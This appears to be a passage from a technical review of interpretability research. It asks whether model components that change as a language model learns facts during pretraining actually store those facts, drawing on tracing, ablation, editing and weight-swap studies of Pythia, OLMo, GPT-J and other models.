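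Removing random components as a control also lowered accuracy substantially, because this model has only 272 components. On the colour questions, removing one of the larger circuits after the final stage lowered accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing the matching random components lowered it to 38–63%. With smaller circuits, removing the random components did as much damage as removing the circuit. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed to the circuit a large drop in accuracy that removing almost any components would have caused.

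The clearest result came from the John and Mary task, whose circuit had a necessity of 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 9% to 13% after the final stage. This is evidence that necessity can fall late in training, though the task doesn't require the model to recall facts.

Li and Subramani also measured *consistency*, which is how much the circuits for different examples of a task share the same components. In five finished models, components that appeared in at least half of the examples typically made up 88.6% of each example's circuit, by one of their two methods. For OLMo 2 1B, they counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. These made up 44% to 67% of each circuit during the first 32 billion tokens, then far less for most of the remaining training. The circuits were thus most consistent when the model could do few of the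 tasks, so finding the same components across examples at an early checkpoint doesn't show that the model has acquired the ability.

### Comparing facts with different acquisition dates

A stronger test for a shared trend is to follow many facts within one run. If the signature for Canada rises when the model learns "Ottawa", and the signature for Kenya rises much later, when it learns "Nairobi", then a trend that affects the whole model can't explain both. Researchers can test this with a standard statistical model:

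$$m_{f,t} = \alpha_f + \gamma_t + \beta\, r_{f,t} + \varepsilon_{f,t}$$

Here $m_{f,t}$ is the signature for fact $f$ at checkpoint $t$, and $r_{f,t}$ is recall of that fact. $\alpha_f$ accounts for lasting differences between facts, $\gamma_t$ accounts for anything that raises or lowers the signature for all facts at once, and $\varepsilon_{f,t}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether the signature rises more for the facts the model is learning at that moment. A measure such as B, which rises equally for every fact, would have a $\beta$ of zero.

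However, this test can't be used with raw tracing effects. If the mechanism always recovers 60% of the gap and the corrupted probability is close to zero, the indirect effect is about 0.6 times recall. The estimate of $\beta$ will then be about 0.6, and the effect will rise at the same time as recall for every fact, even though the mechanism never changes. Researchers therefore need to remove shared trends and also correct for the score's built-in dependence on recall.

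The test also requires a signature that researchers can measure separately for each fact. That excludes signatures of a whole relation, such as the linear formulas in OLMo.

Liu and colleagues found a link between frequency and recall, so the facts that a model learns early from natural text also tend to be more common. Researchers can avoid this by assigning exposures themselves. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which researchers divided book passages into 12 groups of 2,810 and repeated them between 1 and 128 times, depending on the group. They also balanced the groups by how well another model could predict the passages beforehand. If researchers did the same with invented facts, the groups should reach recall at different times only because of the number of exposures.

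### Facts the model never sees

Researchers can also measure the signature for facts that are missing from the training data. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this kind of control in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to study how much better Pythia predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. They needed a control because Pythia's predictions also improve on unseen text, and nobody can observe how the same model would have predicted the passage without training on it.

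They adapted a method from economics called *difference-in-differences*. It takes the improvement on passages the model trained on and subtracts the improvement on held-out passages over the same period:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

$\bar{Y}_c(g)$ is the average log probability at checkpoint $c$ of the passages the model trained on at step $g$. The symbol $\infty$ marks held-out passages, and $g-1$ is the point just before training on the passages. If the average log probability rises by 12 for the trained passages and by 9 for the held-out passages, the estimated effect of training is 3.

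The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither (*parallel trends*). The groups can start at different levels, so they don't have to be equally difficult. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens (*no anticipation*).

Lesci and colleagues measured 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in Pythia's first pass through the deduplicated Pile. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the team grouped together all passages seen between one checkpoint and the next. The immediate effect of training on a passage was larger early in training and followed the learning rate. By the end of the first pass, many groups had no detectable effect, and the most recent groups had the strongest. The smallest model retained nothing measurable, while in larger models the effect was stronger, lasted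 longer, and levelled off after about 25,000 steps.

A simple comparison could have missed the role of timing. The developers of Pythia found that a passage's place in the training order did not affect whether the model memorised it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that their results differ from Pythia's because the two teams used different measures and statistical methods.

The study estimates effects for groups of passages, not individual ones, and it didn't examine the model's internals. The method would also be hard to apply to ordinary facts. By the time the model is trained on a particular text about Canada, its earlier training data has probably stated many times that Ottawa is the capital, so there is no clear period before exposure. Held-out facts of the same kind are hard to find, because a corpus that mentions a country usually mentions its capital.

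Invented facts solve both problems. A researcher could write 200 of them, add a random half to the training data and measure the signature for all 200. If the signature rises by 0.30 for the added facts and 0.28 for the others, only 0.02 of the rise comes from learning those particular facts. The other 0.28 reflects a general change in how the model handles such sentences.

The signature must be measurable on facts the model can't recall. That rules out tracing, which would produce a difference between the groups automatically. Attention from the last position to the subject would be a better choice, since researchers can measure it whether or not the model recalls the answer.

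Whether the parallel-trends assumption holds also depends on the scale. If general improvement doubles every answer's probability, an answer at 0.01 gains 0.01 and one at 0.30 gains 0.30, so the trends are parallel in log probability but not in probability. Random assignment helps because the two groups should then start at similar levels.

### Other runs and other components

Researchers can also check for a connection by repeating a training run with a different random seed. If the signature and recall are connected, a run that learns a fact late should usually develop the signature for it late as well. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing seeds to distinguish properties of the training set-up from accidents of a single run. Some runs may be slower at everything, which would delay both, so researchers should measure each date relative to the average for that run.

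The repeated Pythia runs would allow this test for very common facts. But with only ten runs per size, the correlation between the two dates would have to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Combining many facts would help, though facts from the same run are not independent.

Matched random components provide a control within each run. A researcher who finds that a group of heads changes along with recall can repeat the analysis with random groups of the same size from the same layers. If changes in many of these groups correlate with recall equally well, the correlation does not distinguish the original group from random ones. For ablation, the control should also contain the same types of component, as in the tests on OLMo 2 1B.

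Such a control isn't always available for whole feed-forward layers. In OLMo-7B, every feed-forward layer contributed to the answers, leaving none to use as a control, so researchers would have to work with individual neurons.

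## If they are connected, is the component where the fact is stored?

Suppose a researcher has ruled out a shared trend and shown that a component really does help the model recall that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The claim that this component stores the fact usually rests on an argument like the following:

1. The component's signature appeared when the model began to recall the fact.
2. Recall depends on the component, because the model fails without it.
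3. No other part of the model changed at that time in a way that could explain the recall.
4. Therefore, the component stores the fact.

Timing and dependence can't establish that the component stores the fact, because a component that only retrieves facts would pass both tests. The argument therefore relies on the claim that nothing else changed, which is the hardest of the three to check.

Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on the internals of neural networks and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers commonly reported a score, such as an ablation effect, as if it settled the causal question. Two people audited 30 papers and found the same general pattern, though the exact counts depended on the rules for classifying papers.

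### Essential for recall, but not a store

An attention head that only carries the names of capitals to the end of the prompt stores none of them, but the model needs it to recall them. If the head forms just before the model can name its first capital, it passes the tests of both timing and dependence.

Testing other capitals may not show whether a component stores facts or retrieves them. If removing the component stops the model from recalling Ottawa, Nairobi and Lima, it may be retrieving all three from elsewhere in the model, but removing a layer that stored all three would have the same effect.

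Restoring a component's state doesn't establish that the fact is stored there either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that changing the state of other components might work equally well.

### A network that selects answers stored elsewhere

The clearest counterexample comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, who designed a one-layer transformer that keeps its facts in its embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for a token before any layer processes it. Let $g_r(i)$ be the answer for subject $i$ and relation $r$, and let $v_a$ be a code of +1s and −1s for answer $a$. With $R$ relations, the subject's embedding is a stack of its answers:

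$$x_i = \big(v_{g_1(i)},\; v_{g_2(i)},\; \dots,\; v_{g_R(i)},\; 0\big)$$

The embedding for relation $j$ is all zeros except for the number $j$ in the last place. Attention adds the two embeddings together, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains every answer for the subject, plus the number of the relation. The feed-forward network then computes, for each block $\ell$ of the stack,

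$$\big[v_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+ - \big[-v_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+ , \qquad f_\ell(j) = 2\,|j-\ell|$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero. For the requested relation, $f_\ell(j)$ is 0 and the code comes out unchanged. For any other relation it is at least 2, which makes both brackets zero. Adding up the blocks leaves only the requested answer.

If Canada's embedding held codes for Ottawa, the Canadian dollar and North America, the network would return Ottawa for a prompt about Canada's capital. Changing the capital to Toronto would mean editing only Canada's embedding, since the network contains no information about any country. But without the network, the model could not select among Canada's answers. It would give the same answer to every question about Canada, so with 16 relations it would be right about one time in 16 at best. Ablating the network would therefore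 show that recall depends on it, even though it stores none of the facts.

Another version of the design has no feed-forward network and uses one attention head per relation to copy the right block. Removing the head for capitals would stop the model from recalling any capital, even though the head stores none of them.

Training can produce this kind of solution too. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. Models whose embeddings had at least 128 numbers learned every fact, and a linear formula recovered the answers from the embeddings almost perfectly. They then invented new facts, calculated subject embeddings that would encode them, and left the feed-forward network unchanged. The model recalled many of the new facts without further training. If the feed-forward network had stored the old facts, accuracy on the new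 ones would have been at chance.

They also trained the same kind of model with its subject embeddings fixed at random values, which forced the other weights to store the facts. This model could also reach perfect recall, but with 16 relations it needed embeddings of 512 numbers instead of 128. When the researchers gave it new facts in the same way, its accuracy was near chance. The two models have the same architecture and can learn the same facts equally well, but they store them in different places. Tracking recall and the network's importance during training might not distinguish them.

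The two kinds of model did make different mistakes. A model with learned embeddings of 48 numbers answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were right answers to a different question about the same subject. For a model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, only 39% of errors were of that kind. Researchers could easily record such errors at a larger model's checkpoints, but nobody has yet shown that the errors reveal where a pretrained model stores facts.

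The counterexample proves that the argument for storage is invalid, but not that Pythia or OLMo store facts in their embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues tested how well a probe could read facts about people from the hidden states for their names in five pretrained models. They scored the probe by the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, so ranking it first scores 1 and ranking it second scores 0.5. The average score was 0.44 at the embedding and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually 50% to 80% of the way through the network. Later layers seem to make a lot of information easier to read, but a probe can't show which weights supplied that information or whether the model uses it.

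The counterexample also doesn't especially fit the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified. In "Canada has the capital city of", those layers process "Canada" before the relation appears, so they can't be choosing between the capital and the currency. But they could be converting information from lower layers into a form that later attention heads can use. Recall would then depend on them even if the lower layers stored the fact.

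### One fact in a layer of many

Even if a layer stores facts, a measurement of the whole layer can't show that it stores the fact about Ottawa. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a layer with 100 million parameters could hold 200 million bits, while picking one capital out of 200 takes fewer than eight bits. The layer could gain or lose that fact with no visible change in its average behaviour.

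Tracing a single fact may not solve this problem, because the result can depend on the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples from a tool for tracing and editing facts. When the tool traced the location of the Eiffel Tower, the result peaked at layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with a third wording. The weights were the same each time, so these peaks can't each mark the one layer that holds the fact. The model may store the fact across several layers, or the peak may mark where the model processes a particular sentence. These are only a few examples, but they show why a study of many checkpoints should trace several paraphrases of each fact.

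### Changes that a study doesn't measure

Researchers can rule out a component as the place where a fact is stored only if they measured it. Hakimi and colleagues tracked attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in OLMo-7B, so they would have missed a change in the embeddings or in a few neurons. Embeddings can make up a large share of a small model's weights. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the feed-forward layers of Pythia-160M contain 35% of its weights and the attention heads 17%. Nearly all the rest are in the input and output embeddings, which make up a much smaller share of larger models.

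Attention weights are also a plausible place to store facts. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), small models trained on synthetic facts could reach nearly perfect recall if they had enough attention and feed-forward parameters in total, so more attention parameters could make up for fewer feed-forward ones. A change in a feed-forward layer therefore doesn't rule out that attention stored part of the same information.

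Other experiments do favour feed-forward layers. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* describes further training of Pythia-160M on repeated passages. When a passage appeared once every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention heads memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model with all its weights trainable. When the passage appeared once every 50,000 examples, training only the feed-forward layers or only the attention heads was not enough to memorise it. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) also found that freezing feed-forward layers damaged memorisation most, but that trainable attention also helped. These results make a feed-forward layer a reasonable first guess for where a fact is stored, but they do not justify claiming that nothing else changed.

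Researchers can justify that claim when they build the store themselves. The team behind *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) built feed-forward layers that contained a known set of facts, then tested whether a transformer would use them or memorise the facts in its attention weights. To make the transformer rely on these layers, it was enough to:

- make the transformer and the feed-forward layer share embeddings;
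- remove the connections that carry the hidden state around each layer;
- freeze a normalisation step and two of the attention matrices.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which uses layers built in a similar way, reports that replacing the feed-forward layer changed up to 10% of a model's facts almost perfectly. The claim that the layer stores the facts is well supported in these models because the researchers know what they put into it. Ordinary pretraining doesn't restrict where a fact is stored, so a model can spread it across whichever weights reduce the loss.

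### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

Meng and colleagues' edit of the Space Needle's location treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a middle feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v$. They take the key $k_*$ that the layer produces for "Space Needle" and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

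$C$ summarises the keys that the layer produces for ordinary text, and including it helps keep the edit from affecting other subjects. $\Lambda$ is the vector that makes the second equation hold.

The method can work even if the layer never stored "Seattle". It searches for a value that will produce "Paris", and that value may override information from other layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where edits work best. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could recall, measured the tracing effect for each fact at each layer, and edited each fact separately at nine layers. Their main score was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

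$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

Here $o^*$ is the new answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and editing works best there, a layer with a larger tracing effect should have a higher rewrite score. But at layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

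| What they used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures make tracing look slightly worse than it is. Edit scores averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict among the other layers. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects how poorly edits work in the last layer.

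But high scores can't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise obscured the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly in the noisy-subject task, which is the one most like tracing itself.

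Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still consider tracing informative about which hidden states carry a fact, and credit it with identifying the subject's last token as a good position to edit. Park and Jo found that the best layers to edit overlapped with, but did not exactly match, those that tracing identified. Tracing can therefore identify a useful region on average but fail to locate individual facts.

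A successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact, because edits also succeed in layers where tracing finds little effect. And if many layers could store the fact, showing that one of them helps the model recall it doesn't rule out storage in the others.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) found that editing one well-chosen layer per model works nearly as well as editing each fact's own best layer. On one set of facts about people, edits to GPT-2 XL scored 0.89 with each fact's own best layer, 0.83 with the best single layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by tracing. On most other datasets, the single layer came within about two percentage points of the best possible score. So the best layer for editing seems to depend more on the model than on where it stores any particular fact.

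Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, edited 16 attention heads that earlier methods had linked to truthful answers, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model. A standard edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best edit at each location, random heads did about as well, and so did 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads edited individually. Truthfulness is a general behaviour, so the result may not fully carry over to stored facts. It does show that a comparison with random components can mislead if the edits suit some components better than others.

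### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the problem is the method used to locate facts. They argue that causal tracing and other methods that measure only the effect on the final answer tend to find components that extract and format a fact. Feed-forward layers that look up the fact earlier may have a smaller direct effect on the output.

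To find these lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned either these layers or the components chosen by tracing to make each model give the wrong sport for selected athletes. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions.

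The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. In this test, the models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Consistent with this, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits based on tracing.

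This is much better evidence about storage than a successful edit, because it tests whether the old information survives. But the retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks. In another, the models recovered the facts too easily, and on the more varied facts from Meng and colleagues' dataset, they recovered almost nothing whichever components the researchers had edited. There were also only three sports, so guessing could explain some of the recovered answers. Still, the large difference between the two kinds of edit suggests that storage and retrieval can be separated in practice, and that tracing alone may identify the wrong one.

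### The apparent site varies between models

Much of the evidence for middle feed-forward layers comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models recalled correctly. They ran three tests at the subject's last token:

- *Restoration* is causal tracing applied separately to the attention and feed-forward layers.
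- *Severing* repairs a hidden state but holds one type of layer to its corrupted output, then measures how much of the benefit disappears.
- *Knockout* sets the output of five neighbouring layers of one type to zero and counts how many of the model's top 50 words are still related to the subject.

| Model | Main early site by restoration | Loss when severing attention | Loss when severing feed-forward layers | Early site highlighted by knockout |
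|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Feed-forward | 31% | 70% | Feed-forward |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Feed-forward | 11% | 89% | Feed-forward |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | about 0% | 84% | Attention |

For the two models based on Qwen, severing gives a different result from the other tests. Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. Their explanation is plausible, but the conclusion about Qwen depends on which test one trusts.

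The pattern also has exceptions within families. Early attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, and knockout results suggested that attention was important in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Across the Qwen family, restoration showed that both attention and feed-forward layers contributed. Park and Jo found that early feed-forward layers were the main site in Qwen2.5-7B, with attention second. The evidence therefore supports a larger role for early attention in Qwen, but doesn't show that attention replaces the feed-forward layers.

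Early attention could also matter because many names consist of several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can look anything up. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found components for this step in a Pythia model. An attention head that joined "Space" and "Needle" would be essential for recalling the tower's location, even though the head wouldn't store the location.

None of the 17 models came from the Pythia or OLMo series. A checkpoint study might therefore miss important changes in other parts of the model if it follows only the middle feed-forward layers because they stood out in GPT-2.

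### How much is co-emergence worth?

Co-emergence is still some evidence that a component stores a fact, because a component that stores a fact should usually change when the model acquires the fact. But a component that only retrieves the fact may well change at the same time.

An example with invented numbers shows how little this evidence can be worth. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a component stores a fact or merely retrieves it. Co-emergence has a 0.95 chance of appearing if the component is a store and a 0.85 chance if it is a retriever. Bayes' rule gives the probability of storage after seeing co-emergence:

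$$P(\text{store} \mid \text{seen}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

If the researcher looks for co-emergence and doesn't find it, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{store} \mid \text{not seen}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.25$$

Finding that a component and the model's knowledge of a fact emerge together raises the probability that the component stores the fact from 50% to 53%, while finding that they don't lowers it to 25%. With these numbers, checkpoint studies are more useful for ruling out candidate components than for confirming them.

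The absence of co-emergence is informative only if the measurement is sensitive. If the method misses half of all real changes, the probability of seeing co-emergence falls to 0.475 for a store and 0.425 for a retriever. Not seeing it then lowers the probability that the component is a store only to 48%. A layer-level measurement that can't detect a single fact could easily miss that many changes.

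Timing is stronger evidence of storage when researchers can date many facts separately and a component changes in a way specific to each fact as the model learns it. A retriever that serves every country may have formed long before the model learned a particular country's fact, so it is less likely to change this way. If the chance of seeing changes like these is 0.9 for a store but only 0.2 for a retriever, again with invented numbers, seeing them raises the probability of storage from 50% to 82%.

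This test works best on facts that the model learns long after the retrieval circuit has settled, because a change in the circuit is then less likely to explain the result.

The test also has to measure the right kind of change. Once any part of the model supplies "Ottawa", a retrieval head will start to carry it, so the head's output for Canada changes when the model learns the fact, even if the head's weights stay the same. The selecting network in Ravfogel and colleagues' design behaves this way. If a component's output changes when the model learns a fact, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component stores the fact, because the output of a component that only retrieves it would probably change then too. Changes in the component's own weights are more informative, but training changes nearly all weights at every step, so a researcher would have to show that a particular change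 affects the answer for Canada and not just the model's answers in general.

### When the component changes but recall doesn't

A claim about where a fact is stored also needs to include the stage of training it applies to. In OLMo-7B, many attention heads gained and lost roles while the model kept answering correctly. Suppose a head seems to store the fact about Ottawa at 300 billion tokens but plays no part in recall at 800 billion. The head may have stored the fact until training moved it elsewhere, another component may have held a copy all along, or the head may only have retrieved it from another component. Even if the head did store the fact, it did so only for part of training.

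Even if the retrieval heads change during training, the weights that hold the fact could stay in one feed-forward layer. Turnover is therefore evidence against a fixed location only if the components that change are the ones thought to store the fact.

A peak in causal tracing can also move. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak for Qwen3 shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which is further training to make a model follow requests. Instruction tuning mainly changes how a model responds, so it seems more likely to have changed how Qwen3 processes the prompts than to have moved its facts up six layers. A shift between two pretraining checkpoints could likewise have either cause. A peak that stays in the same layer doesn't prove that a fact stayed in the same weights, because the model could have forgotten the fact and relearned it using different weights in that layer.

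## Which experiments on training can test where a fact is stored?

Checkpoint measurements can't easily distinguish a component that stores a fact from one that retrieves it, because both may change when recall begins. Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening in training. They can prevent or encourage a structure and see which abilities change. They can also move weights between copies of a model saved before and after it learned something, and see whether the memory moves with them.

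### Changing which structures form

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on how BERT attends to grammatically related words. BERT learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. During ordinary training, some of its attention heads each specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. This specialisation appeared suddenly, just as the training loss began to fall steeply. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

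To find out whether the improvement depended on these heads, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in masked words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

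| Attention between related words | Loss | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure lowered accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, by seven points. This probably wasn't because the model got worse overall, since encouraging the structure raised the loss even more but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is a little strong, because the suppressed model still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. They also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

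The experiment also shows why ablating a component after training can mislead. The model may fail without the component because other parts have adapted to it, even if the model could have learned to do without it from the start. Suppressing the component throughout training gives the model a chance to learn an alternative.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the opposite kind of intervention, which made induction heads easier to form. If "Ottawa" followed "Canada" earlier in a text, these heads make "Ottawa" more likely the next time "Canada" appears. To do this, a head has to find the token that came just after the earlier "Canada", so it needs information about two neighbouring positions. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier layer has to supply this information, so a one-layer model can't form induction heads.

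The researchers removed this obstacle by changing the *keys*, the vectors that attention uses to decide where to look. In the altered model, each key is a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1.

In ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. With the altered keys, one-layer models developed this ability too, and deeper models developed it sooner. Barez and colleagues note that ablation couldn't have shown this, because removing a head from a finished model only tests whether that model depends on it. Still, the altered keys would help any computation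 that uses neighbouring tokens. The researchers caution that large models may also use other mechanisms, and that the mechanism may change later in training.

Neither experiment concerns facts. Suppressing a head that retrieves capitals might make the model learn every capital late, much as patching attention sped up recall for everyone in the invented biographies. Both results are about what a model needs to learn, and it may need a retrieval head to learn facts that it stores elsewhere.

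### Restoring old weights after forgetting

Nguyen and colleagues tested storage more directly by restoring part of an earlier checkpoint. Their model had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. They trained it on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits to predict each bit from the ones before it. Because the bits were random, the model could exceed 50% accuracy only by memorising the sequences.

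After 40,000 steps, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones and trained for another 40,000 steps. By the end, the model had learned the new set and forgotten the original one. They then built a hybrid from two checkpoints, one saved just before the switch and one at the end:

$$\theta_{\text{hybrid}} = (\text{Attention}_{\text{end}},\ \text{MLP}_{\text{before switch}})$$

One such experiment was a component swap, which created a hybrid model from the final model's attention weights and feed-forward weights from earlier in training. Without any further training, the hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. The final model had forgotten those sequences, so restoring the old feed-forward weights must have brought the memory back.

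The swap suggests that the feed-forward weights stored the sequences, but it doesn't prove this alone, for the same reason that ablation doesn't. If the attention weights had stored the sequences all along, and the old feed-forward network was only needed to read them, restoring that network would also bring recall back. This is unlikely after 40,000 steps of training on other sequences, but it remains possible because the hybrid's attention weights developed from weights trained on the original set.

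Another of the study's experiments helps rule this out. Nguyen and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward network, and the model still learned to predict new sequences. Only the feed-forward weights changed, so anything the model learned about those sequences had to be stored there. This shows that the feed-forward network can store sequences, and the swap adds evidence that it also does so when the attention weights are trained too.

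The recovery was only partial. If, for example, the model had predicted 95% of bits correctly before the switch and the hybrid predicted 70%, the hybrid would have recovered 20 of the 45 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The attention weights may have held the rest of the information and lost it. Another possibility is that the old feed-forward network no longer works properly with the new attention weights. Attention passes the feed-forward network a code for the sequence so far, and if training on the new set has changed this code, the old network will process it incorrectly even if the information stored in the network is intact.

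To separate these explanations, researchers could keep a few sequences in the training data both before and after the switch as a control. Both halves of the hybrid would then come from models that knew these sequences, so a drop in accuracy on them would measure how poorly the two halves fit together. If accuracy fell further on the forgotten sequences than on these, the difference would suggest that attention had held part of the memory. The reverse hybrid, with old attention and new feed-forward weights, would also be useful, but the study doesn't report one.

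The result is also hard to extend to Pythia or OLMo. The model had one layer, so a swap only had to distinguish between attention and a single feed-forward network, whereas OLMo-7B has 32 layers of each. The data contained no names, relations or paraphrases, so the task is closer to reciting a passage than to recalling a fact. The model's vocabulary had only two symbols, so it had no embeddings for individual subjects and could not store each subject's facts in that subject's embedding, which is the arrangement Ravfogel and colleagues found.

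### Replacing the weights that changed when a model learned a fact

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) replaced weights in OLMo-7B, a model of ordinary size. They fine-tuned a late pretraining checkpoint on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested whether the model could complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". The model had never been trained on that sentence, so it had to combine the new fact with what it had already learned about Tokyo.

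For each component $C$, they asked how much the answer would improve if the original model received only that component's new weights. They call this the *informative* score:

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

Here $R$ measures how well the original model answers, for example by the log probability of "Japanese", and $W_C$ and $W'_C$ are the component's weights before and after fine-tuning. A component that only processes the new information needs a different test. Its weights don't have to change, but its output should become more useful when earlier layers supply the new fact. The *downstream* score measures this:

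$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

Here $y_C$ is the component's output when it keeps its old weights $W_C$ but receives the input $z'_C$ that it would get from updated earlier layers. A third score identifies components that prepare the input for the ones holding the new information. The distinction between these scores is almost exactly the one between storage and retrieval, though Feng and colleagues estimated the scores with a linear approximation instead of making every replacement.

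For facts about where people live, early and middle feed-forward layers at the person's name had the highest informative scores. Later feed-forward layers and attention heads at the end of the prompt had high downstream scores. For facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the researchers asked for the mayor of the city that contains a particular temple. In this case, late feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt had the highest informative scores. Some late attention heads also had informative scores in both cases, which suggests that they stored part of the new information.

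Feng and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, counting from zero. A model that hasn't learned the facts scores about 9.

| Frozen layers | Residence facts | What follows from them | Mayor facts | What follows from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
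| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All 32 | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly with either group of layers frozen, so neither group is the only possible place to store them. Tests of simple recall couldn't detect a difference, which appeared only when the model had to use a fact to infer something else. A model with residence facts only in its last eight layers can recall that John Doe lives in Tokyo, but it seems to retrieve this too late to look up the language spoken there.

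Freezing some weights forces the fact into the others, so it shows where a fact can be stored, which may not be where ordinary training stores it. The informative scores don't have this problem because they come from a model trained with no weights frozen.

### Moving a way of using facts

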